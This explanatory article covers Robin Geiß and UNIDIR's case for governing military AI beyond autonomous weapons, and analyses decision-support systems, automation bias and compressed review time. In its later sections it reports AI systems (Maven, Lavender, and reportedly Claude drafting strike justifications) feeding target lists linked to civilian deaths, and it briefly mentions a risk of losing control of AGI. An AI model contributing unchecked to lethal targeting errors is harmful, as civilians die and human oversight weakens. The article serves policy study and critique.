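# Robin Geiß on military AI beyond weapons and AI decision-support systems

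## From the law of autonomous weapons to UNIDIR, 2015 to 2022

Robin Geiß (also spelled Geiss) is a German international lawyer who has directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, since April 2021. He became known for his work on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. As director he has argued that rules for military AI must also cover the software that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting support and advice to commanders. UNIDIR published a report on this wider subject, *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, in 2023.

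Much of this software consists of AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), which analyse data and give a military user assessments, predictions or recommendations. A person still formally decides, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks without further human action. Armed forces already develop and use AI-DSS in decisions about force, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), a report from the University of Southern Denmark.

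### Geiß on autonomous weapons

Geiß came to the subject from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions when they attack. He worked on IHL as a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2004 and 2005 and again from 2007 to 2010. After a professorship in Potsdam, he moved to the University of Glasgow in 2013, where he directed the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security.

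Geiß's first policy study of autonomous weapons was *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a report for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. He argued that law and ethics both forbid handing "critical decisions", which he defined as those affecting the rights to life and physical integrity, to completely autonomous systems, and that a human being must keep the final decision over life and death. No completely autonomous weapon existed yet, but he saw a clear trend towards more autonomy. He wanted Germany to press at the UN for the highest possible degree of human control over critical decisions and for a binding ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons.

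In April 2016 he took up a narrower problem, accountability, at a UN expert meeting in Geneva. The *Programme of Work* (2016) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists him in a session on the subject. Lawyers usually hold people responsible for what they could control or foresee. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its user can control or foresee what it does, and many feared an "accountability gap" in which nobody answers for its mistakes. In his statement *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Geiß (2016) denied that the gap was inevitable. He was more confident about holding states responsible than individuals, whose criminal responsibility he thought conceptually harder to establish, and he rejected holding the robot itself accountable.

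A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches a rule that binds it. Geiß thought attribution was straightforward, because if a member of a state's armed forces decides to send a robot on a combat mission, everything the robot does counts as that state's conduct. Breach is harder to establish, because some rules of IHL require fault (intent, recklessness or negligence) and others do not, and lawyers disagree about which are which. Geiß imagined a commander who fields a thoroughly tested and duly authorised weapon that unexpectedly violates the law on a confusing battlefield. The commander neither intended this nor acted carelessly, and a robot has no intentions. If the rule requires fault, it may be impossible to show that the state broke it.

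Geiß proposed two remedies, which he thought should ideally work together. The first was for states to accept either strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, or a presumption of liability that the state would have to rebut. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 offered a precedent, though he admitted the idea needed more thought for systems whose purpose is to cause damage. The second was to give states duties to reduce risk before they deploy a weapon, and to hold them responsible for neglecting those duties. He based these duties on Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, but nobody had worked out what it demands of a state with autonomous weapons. He warned that such duties would "remain empty shells" until somebody did. His suggestions included automatic deactivation devices, real-time monitoring and cautious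 programming, so that a weapon double-checks or shoots second. The duties would be light for a robot in a predetermined area without people and very heavy in a city.

That statement is milder than the report of the year before. Geiß now told the diplomats that it went too far either to ban autonomous weapons because of these risks or to accept whatever risk remained after a weapons review, the legal check on new weapons that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Yet within a week he repeated at NATO headquarters that critical decisions should not go to fully autonomous systems, according to the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016). He probably wanted to rule out fully autonomous killing on principle and to manage everything short of it as a risk, but he did not say where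 the line between the two lay.

In the same period, Geiß edited *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), a book on law, ethics and policy, with Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck and two other lawyers. Its closing chapter, *Present futures* (Bhuta, Beck and Geiß, 2016), called the autonomous weapon an "as-yet unrealized future potentiality" whose definition remained open to dispute, and quoted a warning that visions of the future can "draw attention away from other possibilities". A handbook chapter also titled *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Geiß and Lahmann, 2018) asked whether IHL suits the conduct of such machines at all, since IHL was written for human beings. An AI-DSS raises the same doubt, but less visibly, because a human being still gives the order.

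*Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* is the University of Glasgow's case study on this research for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research at British universities. It credits Geiß with shaping German policy, informing the ICRC's positions and helping to build consensus through the UN, NATO and the G7. It also says that Norway's state pension fund barred investment in certain autonomous weapons after he briefed a government committee in 2019. The university wrote the case study to demonstrate impact, and much of its evidence consists of letters from people who had invited him or worked with him. The case study credits him with making "meaningful human control" a central concern in Germany, but the Berlin institute SWP, in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), was still urging the government to define "human control".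 He may well have influenced the vocabulary of German policy, but evidence that he influenced its substance is harder to find.

The case study lists five publications, all about autonomous weapons, so its opening reference to AI in military decision-making may not mean that the wider argument was already in place.

### UNIDIR and the weapons talks

UN Secretary-General António Guterres named Geiß director of UNIDIR in February 2021. France proposed the institute in 1978, and it opened in Geneva in 1980. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly made it autonomous in 1982 and approved its statute in 1984. UNIDIR describes its work as independent research in support of member states and others concerned with disarmament. It makes no rules, and states do not have to follow its advice. Its main source of funds is voluntary contributions from member states (UNIDIR 2020), so it has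 no secure income of its own and depends largely on the governments it advises.

The director answers to a board of trustees and reports each year to the General Assembly. The board endorsed UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025) before it went to the Assembly. UNIDIR's research papers, by contrast, state their authors' views, so they do not show what Geiß thinks. In his first year in office, he described himself in Genève internationale's *The Interview* as a kind of "chief innovator" and mentioned AI only in passing, between space security and the risk of nuclear war.

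The main forum for the subject in those years was the UN discussions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, 87 states and 18 experts attended the May 2014 meeting. In 2016, 34 experts attended, and states agreed unanimously on recommendations for the first time.

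The experts had a narrow mandate. Under the 2016 text, which UNODA reproduces, they were to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention. A program that sorts drone footage for an intelligence officer is not a weapon, so delegates could mention it but had no instruction to write rules for it. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, parallel talks on autonomous weapons and related military AI took place elsewhere only from 2023.

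In the talks, states could not agree on what exactly a human should control. The introduction to a UNIDIR study, reproduced in Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), lists their suggestions: the weapon, its critical functions, the attack, the targeting process, and the final decision to use force. The targeting process involves far more than the weapon, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) illustrated in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* with a diagram of critical decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. UNIDIR published the study before Geiß arrived, so the institute was already interested in the decisions that precede the use of a weapon.

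### One strike through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from a commander's aims through finding, checking and approving a target to the attack and the assessment of its effects. Merel Ekelhof had described it in detail two years earlier in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), drawing on NATO doctrine, targeting courses and exercises, and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. The paper divides the cycle into six phases, which can be illustrated with an invented strike.

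Suppose a coalition is at war with a state whose rockets are hitting a port. The coalition's political leaders approve broad sets of targets, including the enemy's rocket forces and their supplies, and put a joint force commander in charge of the campaign.

In phase 1, the commander turns the political aim into military tasks: stopping the rocket fire and keeping harm to civilians within set limits. An AI-DSS could help even at this stage, for instance by simulating how the enemy might respond to different plans.

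Phase 2, target development, takes far more work. Analysts study how the rocket force gets its supplies and where it is vulnerable, which can take months. An AI-DSS is most useful in this phase. It sorts weeks of drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls, picks out a warehouse at the edge of a town where lorries seen near the launch sites keep stopping, and nominates it as a probable rocket store. Staff then vet the target by checking whether the intelligence is correct, and validate it by checking whether it serves the commander's aims and is lawful to attack. A board with legal and political advisers discusses the target, and the commander puts it on the list of priority targets.

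In phase 3, planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. An AI-DSS predicts that a strike at night will kill hardly any civilians, because it misclassifies the men who load the lorries after dark as enemy soldiers. Planners already used software at this stage when Ekelhof wrote. She mentions one tool that calculates a weapon's effect and another, DCiDE, that estimates collateral damage.

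By phase 4, the system has ranked the warehouse above forty other targets and recommended a strike at three in the morning. The commander weighs the advice and agrees, gives final approval, and assigns the target to the air force.

The weapon appears only in phase 5, when the air force plans the mission and carries it out in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In this story, a pilot drops a guided bomb on the warehouse. With an autonomous weapon, the commander might at this stage send a drone over the district to hunt for rocket lorries, and the drone would search for a lorry, recognise it and strike it without further instructions. The Federal Academy for Security Policy's *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that completes all six steps by itself.

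Phase 6 is the assessment of whether the strike worked and whether it was lawful. Software that compares images from before and after the strike may help produce the results, which go back to phase 1.

Ekelhof stresses that in practice the phases overlap and run backwards as well as forwards, and that troops defending themselves skip most of them. Armed forces outside NATO may also work differently.

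Suppose the warehouse held flour, and the lorries belonged to a bakery and passed the launch sites because they supplied the villages nearby. The pilot hit the intended building, and a commander had approved the attack after legal advice. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss names three legal judgements that rest on intelligence: whether the target is a military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, and whether the precautions are effective. The false inference in phase 2 made all three judgements wrong. The building was not a military objective, the attack brought no military advantage to weigh against the deaths, and the commander's precaution of striking at night failed because the bakery had a night shift, which the strike killed.

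In 2018, Ekelhof had pointed out that target selection takes place over several phases and need not involve a weapon. She cited an estimate that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. She therefore wanted the debate to shift from autonomous weapons to "autonomous targeting". She thought that software might increase human control by helping commanders understand the situation better, but that careless use could cause an unacceptable loss of control.

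Her argument also bears on a common defence of autonomous weapons. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that such weapons can be lawful in many situations if the state follows steps like NATO's and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use them. This defence depends entirely on human judgement in the earlier phases of targeting, where an AI-DSS is used.

A working group of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation had already raised this difficulty in November 2015, a month after Geiß's report for the same foundation. (He is not among the members it names.) In *Les nouvelles technologies militaires numériques et les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2015), the group asked how great the risk was that political and military leaders would believe they were deciding freely while choosing among options that a computer had prepared. It considered autonomous functions in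 strategic command systems a graver development than those in tactical weapons, because the strategic functions directly affect political control over the use of force.

In 2015, Geiß's test was that a human being must have the final decision over life and death. The strike on the warehouse passes this test because the commander decided and the pilot fired. But both relied on a judgement that software had largely formed, and the strike involved no autonomous weapon for the weapons talks to discuss.

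## The case for governing more than weapons, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023 UNIDIR published *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study of the software that armed forces can use before anyone selects or attacks a target. Grand-Clément wrote it mainly for disarmament diplomats, and the views in it are hers rather than Geiß's. Five European governments and Microsoft funded the programme behind it.

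### Eighteen tasks before the attack

Grand-Clément drew up a list of military tasks from earlier studies, then checked it in September 2022 with former soldiers, government representatives and technical specialists. At a workshop that October, experts discussed what AI could do for each task. She interviewed more experts in August and September 2023 to check the results. Her lists cover what was already technically feasible and what experts thought likely to be feasible by about 2035, whether or not any armed force had bought it.

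She ended up with 18 "upstream" tasks in four areas. Selecting a target and attacking it are "downstream" tasks, which she left out.

| Area | Tasks | Examples of what AI could do in 2023 | Examples of what experts expected by about 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Eight, including target analysis, choice of weapons, estimates of collateral damage and mission planning | Map a network to find its most valuable targets; calculate basic patterns of civilian life | Give a first opinion on legal questions before a human adviser does |
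| Information management | Seven, including combining, analysing and summarising surveillance data | Work out where a picture was taken | Fuse data from many kinds of sensor into one picture of the battlefield |
| Logistics | Two: supporting a deployment, and monitoring people and equipment | Analyse the best routes and means of transport | Predict more accurately when supplies will run low |
| Training | One: training and simulation | Supply virtual opponents that match a trainee's level | Design and run whole wargames |

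The distinction between upstream and downstream is less clear than it sounds. Grand-Clément counts target analysis, which she defines as identifying the most relevant targets, as upstream. Her list would therefore include the software that nominated the warehouse in the hypothetical strike, alongside software that schedules repairs.

She listed five benefits and ten risks for command, information, logistics and training together, because her experts thought that the effects of AI hardly differed between the four areas. The benefits are the analysis of large amounts of data, faster analysis and communication, better planning, greater safety and security, and savings in staff time. Some of her examples still belong to one area. Logistics might cost less because people make fewer errors, and brigades might need fewer planners.

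Several of the risks come from the technology itself. AI may lack good data, reach conclusions that nobody can explain, misread human behaviour, or be hacked or fed false information. Other risks come from how people use it. Staff may rely on a system too much and collect only the data it can process. Planners may lose their skills through disuse and have nothing to fall back on when the power or the computers fail. Operations may speed up until people cannot follow them, and allies may find that their systems give different advice. Nobody knows how much human control a supposedly "low-risk" task needs. Her last risk is that the effects of all this are unknown.

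Grand-Clément doubted some of the promised benefits. For example, experts hoped for faster communication along the chain of command, but few of the capabilities she listed would provide it. She also thought people could still control the pace of operations as long as they took part in them. That is true, but a commander whose enemy is speeding up may feel pressure to do the same.

She observed that software that helps analyse targets is less conspicuous than a machine that attacks them, so decision-makers may find it less controversial and adopt it more readily. She conceded that upstream uses may not have the same consequences for escalation and loss of life as weapons do. But they influence what happens downstream, and she wanted both national strategies and international discussions to cover them.

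### Geiß at the Security Council

Geiß briefed the UN Security Council a year later, on 21 October 2024, at a meeting on scientific developments and peace that Switzerland had called. According to the verbatim record, *9753rd meeting* (2024), he said that technology was moving from assisting people to enhancing them and then to replacing them. His example was robots that dispose of bombs or provide fire support. He did not mention decision support or targeting, but an AI-DSS could follow the same path if officers came to approve whatever it recommended.

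Geiß also criticised the "siloed nature of today's international arms control architecture", which he thought did little to help states share knowledge or analyse new trends coherently. His criticism resembles the complaint that the weapons talks leave out the software around the weapon, but he was speaking about technology in general.

His remark about compressed time is easy to misread. Electricity grids took half a century to reach 100 million homes, he said, whereas ChatGPT reached the same number in two months, and policymakers therefore had drastically less time to react. He meant governments responding to new technology, not soldiers in combat. (The comparison is also a little unfair to the grid, since ChatGPT could use cables that other people had already laid.)

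He discussed two technologies at length, quantum technology and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many contexts as flexibly as a person. Quantum technology could make today's encryption useless, detect objects underground or underwater, and run AI models too large for current computers. He feared that people might lose control of AGI or fail to keep its goals in line with human values.

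Geiß asked the Council to hold regular "horizon-scanning dialogues" on science and technology, a format it had used before, and to draw on the expertise of UN bodies, including UNIDIR, through briefings. Both requests were for better information rather than rules. In its summary the next day, UNIDIR (2024) wrote that he had highlighted "the need for global governance frameworks", but the record contains no such call. He came closest when he suggested that the dialogues could consider how to interpret existing law in the light of new technology.

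### The argument in steps

Neither Grand-Clément nor Geiß set out the case for wider rules as a single argument. It can be put together as follows:

1. Armed forces are adopting AI for many tasks besides weapons.
2. These tasks influence decisions to use force.
3. AI brings many of the same risks to these tasks as it brings to autonomous weapons.
4. International talks have dealt mainly with autonomous weapons.
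5. Technology is advancing so fast that governments cannot afford to wait.
6. Existing law does not deal with these risks well enough.

Therefore, states should agree on rules for military AI that cover these tasks as well as weapons.

Geiß told the Council that technology was moving faster than governments (premise 5), and his criticism of silos is a general version of premise 4. He came closer to premise 1 in a 2026 lecture in Beijing. According to the journalist Carol Yang, he warned that AI was reshaping military operations on a grand scale, although he named autonomous weapons as one of the causes. He had also edited the *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with Henning Lahmann. He evidently regarded the subject as wider than weapons, because the book includes chapters on AI-enabled military decisions and on planning operations, though other people wrote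 them.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 come from Grand-Clément. Her study gives less support to premise 1, because she mapped what AI could do rather than what armed forces do with it. For actual use, Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) points to reports about Israel's operations in Gaza and the war between Russia and Ukraine.

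Premise 6 is the weak point. Grand-Clément called for wider discussions, but people can discuss a risk without needing a new rule for it. Anyone arguing for new rules has to show that existing law falls short, which neither she nor Geiß tried to do in these texts.

### Whether existing law is enough

IHL already binds the person who decides, whatever tool that person uses. A commander who attacks a bakery on bad advice has the same duties whether the advice came from a program or a human analyst. States also agree that humans remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. On this view, new rules for AI-DSS would be redundant and might even imply that the existing rules had not applied.

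The objection is correct that there is no legal vacuum, but the duty to take precautions does not specify how far a commander should trust a probability score. Blanchard and Bruun explain that it is widely accepted that IHL permits some reliance on machines, within limits, but that the exact limits are disputed. They ask whether relying on probabilistic advice might erode duties that depend on the circumstances of each attack. It may also be hard to establish afterwards why the software gave its advice, and which of the many people who designed, trained and used it should answer for a mistake.

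Weapons reviews under Article 36 clearly cover new autonomous weapons, but it is unclear how far they extend to AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS). The ICRC argues that states should review an AI-DSS if it is built into a weapon platform or influences how they use weapons. States have not yet addressed the question systematically.

One chapter of Geiß's handbook, *Employment of AI in Decisions on the Use of Force*, can be cited for or against Premise 6. It warns that serious dangers remain even under human control, because people may trust the AI too much or be unable to keep up with it, and concludes that states must develop and deploy AI with the utmost care. If states already have that duty, they still need an account of what it requires, including how to test a system, what to tell its users, and when to distrust it. Geiß had complained in 2016 of the same gap in the duty to ensure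 respect for the law. Premise 6 therefore holds in a modest form. The gap calls for agreed interpretations and procedures, but not obviously for a new treaty.

### One label for many systems

A second objection is to the term "military AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, surveyed systems from target recommendation to office email and found that their problems differ too much to be covered in one debate. Face recognition raises worries about ethnic bias and false matches. A program that analyses intercepted Russian speech is more likely to have trouble with a dialect. Software that predicts repairs may learn too little from the worst failures, because the data are often lost when an aircraft crashes. GAMECHANGER, a tool that helps American defence staff search their department's rules, raises few concerns. The researchers conclude that nobody should try to regulate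 "AI" as such, and that attempts could produce rules that are "unworkable or downright foolish".

This seriously weakens premise 3 and Grand-Clément's finding that the effects of AI hardly vary between areas. Her experts may have found few differences partly because they were discussing AI in general. Bad data may cause both a wrong repair date and a wrong name on a target list, but the two errors call for different safeguards.

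The objection does not show that rules should stop at weapons. Wood and colleagues also worry about software that recommends targets, because it may let people offload the decision about who might live or die. They add that software for processing intelligence can make the same mistakes, and that only the significance of its output differs. They want critics and regulators to specify which system and which task they mean.

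Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with AI-DSS used in targeting. They found that both change the part people play in decisions to use force. Both may also be unreliable for similar reasons: poor data, opaque workings, bias, enemy manipulation, and conditions their designers did not foresee. IHL's rules on attacks apply to both, and both make it harder to say who is accountable, but the two kinds of system have more differences than similarities.

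| | Autonomous weapon | AI-DSS in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | The attack phase | Potentially every phase |
| Effect of a false identification | The weapon may strike at once | Harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it |
| Main worry about the user | Cannot foresee or control what the weapon will do | Relies too heavily on the output, partly through automation bias |
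| Legal assessment | The user makes it before activation, and events may overtake it | The output shapes the assessment itself |
| Law beyond IHL | Little explored | Human rights law matters more, because of surveillance and data collection |

A rule written for weapons will often fail to address decision-support systems, and vice versa. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate do not help an officer who has thirty seconds to question a system's recommendation. That officer needs time, training and a way to challenge the recommendation.

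A system can also switch from one kind to the other. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which a person decides to engage the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system does so itself. An AI-DSS can effectively become an autonomous weapon if its operator merely approves its recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun warn that separate rules for the two could overlap or contradict each other.

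Blanchard and Bruun see three options for states: bring AI-DSS into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a dedicated process, or take no specific approach and hope that broader work on military AI will cover them. The first would save time and use a decade of expertise, but it could give the talks too much to cover. The second would need new money and expertise. The third is flexible, but likely to produce only general statements. Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three and that the choice is political, though they recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is necessary.

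The case for wider rules holds up best against both objections if it is narrowed. "Beyond weapons" works as an agenda for discussion, but rules need a more specific subject, and software that nominates targets is the obvious place to start.

### General Assembly resolution 79/239

In late 2024 states took up the governance of military AI beyond weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a draft resolution on military AI in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and more than 60 delegations co-sponsored it. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. On 24 December the full Assembly adopted it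 as resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record.

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) covers both weapons and "systems that support military operations", but does not name decision-support systems. States affirmed that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning. They listed dangers such as an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, but also thought AI might help armed forces obey IHL and protect civilians.

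The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the views of states and on existing and emerging proposals for rules, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It also asked him to invite the views of the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session and stressed that this work should complement the weapons talks.

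The resolution's operative paragraphs mostly encourage states to assess, discuss and share knowledge, and none obliges a state to change how it uses an AI-DSS. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, this was the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which states had previously discussed in smaller groups outside the UN. One of these was REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. SIPRI notes that REAIM already covered more than autonomous weapons. Every UN member could now discuss the software that the weapons talks left out, and the Assembly took it up again a year later in resolution 80/58.

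## Automation bias and compressed decision time, 2024 to 2026

At the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, a year after his briefing to the Security Council, Geiß counted the integration of AI into weapons and military decision-making "at scale" among the new threats to security. He said that failure to adapt to these threats could undermine strategic stability, according to UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025). Strategic stability usually means that nuclear-armed rivals see nothing to gain from striking first.

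He gave more detail in June 2026, when UNIDIR launched a centre on AI, peace and security. In an interview for UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), he said that AI could make armed forces more efficient and improve their decisions, but could also speed up fighting, create new paths to escalation and make miscalculation more likely in a crisis. He was more worried about the cumulative effect of AI on military systems, cyber operations, infrastructure and public information than about any single application. This warning is hard to test because it is so broad that no single experiment or incident could refute it.

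Two narrower claims are easier to test. One is that people accept a machine's advice too readily, and the other is that machines leave them too little time to question it. Geiß did not use the term "automation bias" on either occasion, but UNIDIR's researchers do.

### UNIDIR's analysis of the risks

Resolution 79/239 invited views on military AI, and UNODA published UNIDIR's contribution in 2025. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the institute's work on security and technology, wrote it with five colleagues. They divided the risks into technological risks, security risks, and legal, policy and ethical risks.

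Several of the technological risks would affect an AI-DSS before anyone reads its advice. In some places civilians customarily carry arms, and a system whose training data omit this may mistake them for a threat. If most of the fighters in the data are men, a surveillance drone's software may classify a civilian man as a fighter. A system that passed its tests in a desert may fail in snow.

The submission defines automation bias as "over-relying on AI recommendations without question". It also describes the opposite human risk, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust AI and ignore it altogether. Poor interfaces and too little training can make both worse. The passage is only a few lines long and presents no evidence itself, but it refers readers to UNIDIR's earlier publications.

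The researchers describe a "flash war", in which two enemies' systems react to each other within microseconds and escalate a crisis before any commander can intervene. They call this perverse yet plausible, but give no real example. They also describe a slower danger that fits AI-DSS better, in which a decision aid might recommend an aggressive course or an officer might misread its recommendation.

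### How automation bias works

Reviewers have limited attention, and when a system is usually right, they learn that checking it is rarely worth the effort. The more reliable the system is, the less they check and the less likely they are to notice its occasional mistakes. Officers may also have to explain why they rejected a recommendation, but nobody asks them why they accepted one.

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both with students in a simulated cockpit. Some students had only their instruments, which were always accurate, while others also had a computer that monitored events and was occasionally wrong. Students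 with the computer missed 41 percent of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the computer gave a false instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) report a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, whose described competence varied, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly towards algorithm aversion. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

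If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course might do more harm than good, because it would move people from suspicion to unearned confidence. But Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, who faced no enemy and no consequences. Officers have training and legal advisers that these people lacked, as well as superiors who want results.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known reports of hurried review come from Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, that the Israeli army used two systems to find targets. The Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, told him that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man,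 and that the army had found Lavender to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records, so the two figures remain allegations by anonymous officers.

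They are still useful for showing what hurried review can do. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer gets through 180 recommendations in an hour and 1,000 in about five and a half hours. The number of mistakes that get past the reviewer is:

mistakes passed = recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − share of mistakes caught)

If 10 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, there are 100 mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of them approves 50 wrong recommendations, and one who catches a tenth approves 90. Both catch rates are assumptions, and the real rate would depend on what the reviewer checks and how long the review takes. For example, if the software has confused a male teacher with a militant, confirming that the target is a man won't reveal the mistake.

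Reviewing the same 1,000 recommendations at ten minutes each would take one person about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour working days. An army would need 21 reviewers to finish the whole list in one day. Shortening each review is easier than adding reviewers or accepting a shorter list.

The formula also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety. Suppose better software cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 10 to 5 percent but produces ten times as many recommendations. If the catch rate stays the same, five times as many mistakes get through.

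### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought an increase of about this size. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but the average does not show how long each target was reviewed, because planners had prepared lists in advance and many people worked on them.

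Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). It drew partly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude also helped draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Air Force Times. If so, mistakes in the target analysis could carry over into the legal review meant to catch them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decisions.

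On the first morning, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but walls had separated the two for a decade.

Journalists have given different accounts of AI's part in the Iran school strike. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts behind the target lists. In July, CNN's sources said that senior officers had been warned that old targets needed fresh checks. According to Consortium News' *US Commanders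 ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), which relays CNN's story, the officers ignored the warnings out of "expediency" because they did not want to delay the lists.

The claim that AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) repeated the claim in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates AI's role because, according to Erfan's own summary, the investigators also blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

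According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American reporting, some of Cooper's staff over-relied on Maven by expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting defects in them. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

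This looks like an error of omission. Nobody has shown that Maven selected the school and led an officer to attack it. The staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance, although the company says the software was never meant to give one. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so even this reading is based on leaks.

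The evidence that decision time was compressed is stronger, though AI was not the only cause. The commanders reportedly chose to continue after people warned them. Three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may have missed a fresh check because of the campaign's speed and scale. Haste can also kill people without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Maven changed how many targets a commander could expect to strike in a day, and therefore how much checking the staff had to do.

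Minab is evidence about the danger to civilians, but it gives little support to Geiß's larger worry about strategic stability. The case for that worry is still mostly theoretical.

### Precaution and proportionality

IHL requires attackers to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and cancelling the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be disproportionate. These duties depend on someone having time to examine the target.

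Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examined the reports about Israel with these duties in mind. They argue that AI-DSS increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets rather than merely helping people decide, and that this can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They say cognitive bias, system error and speed distort oversight.

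The verification the law requires depends on what is "feasible". A unit under fire may be unable to do more than glance at a recommendation, and the law allows for that. But in a planned campaign, the commander helps to set the pace. If there are only 20 seconds for each target because the commander wants 1,000 targets by tomorrow, it is hard to see why the lack of time should excuse the lack of verification. Poor verification also undermines the proportionality assessment, because an officer cannot weigh the harm to the people in a building against the value of the attack without finding out who is inside.

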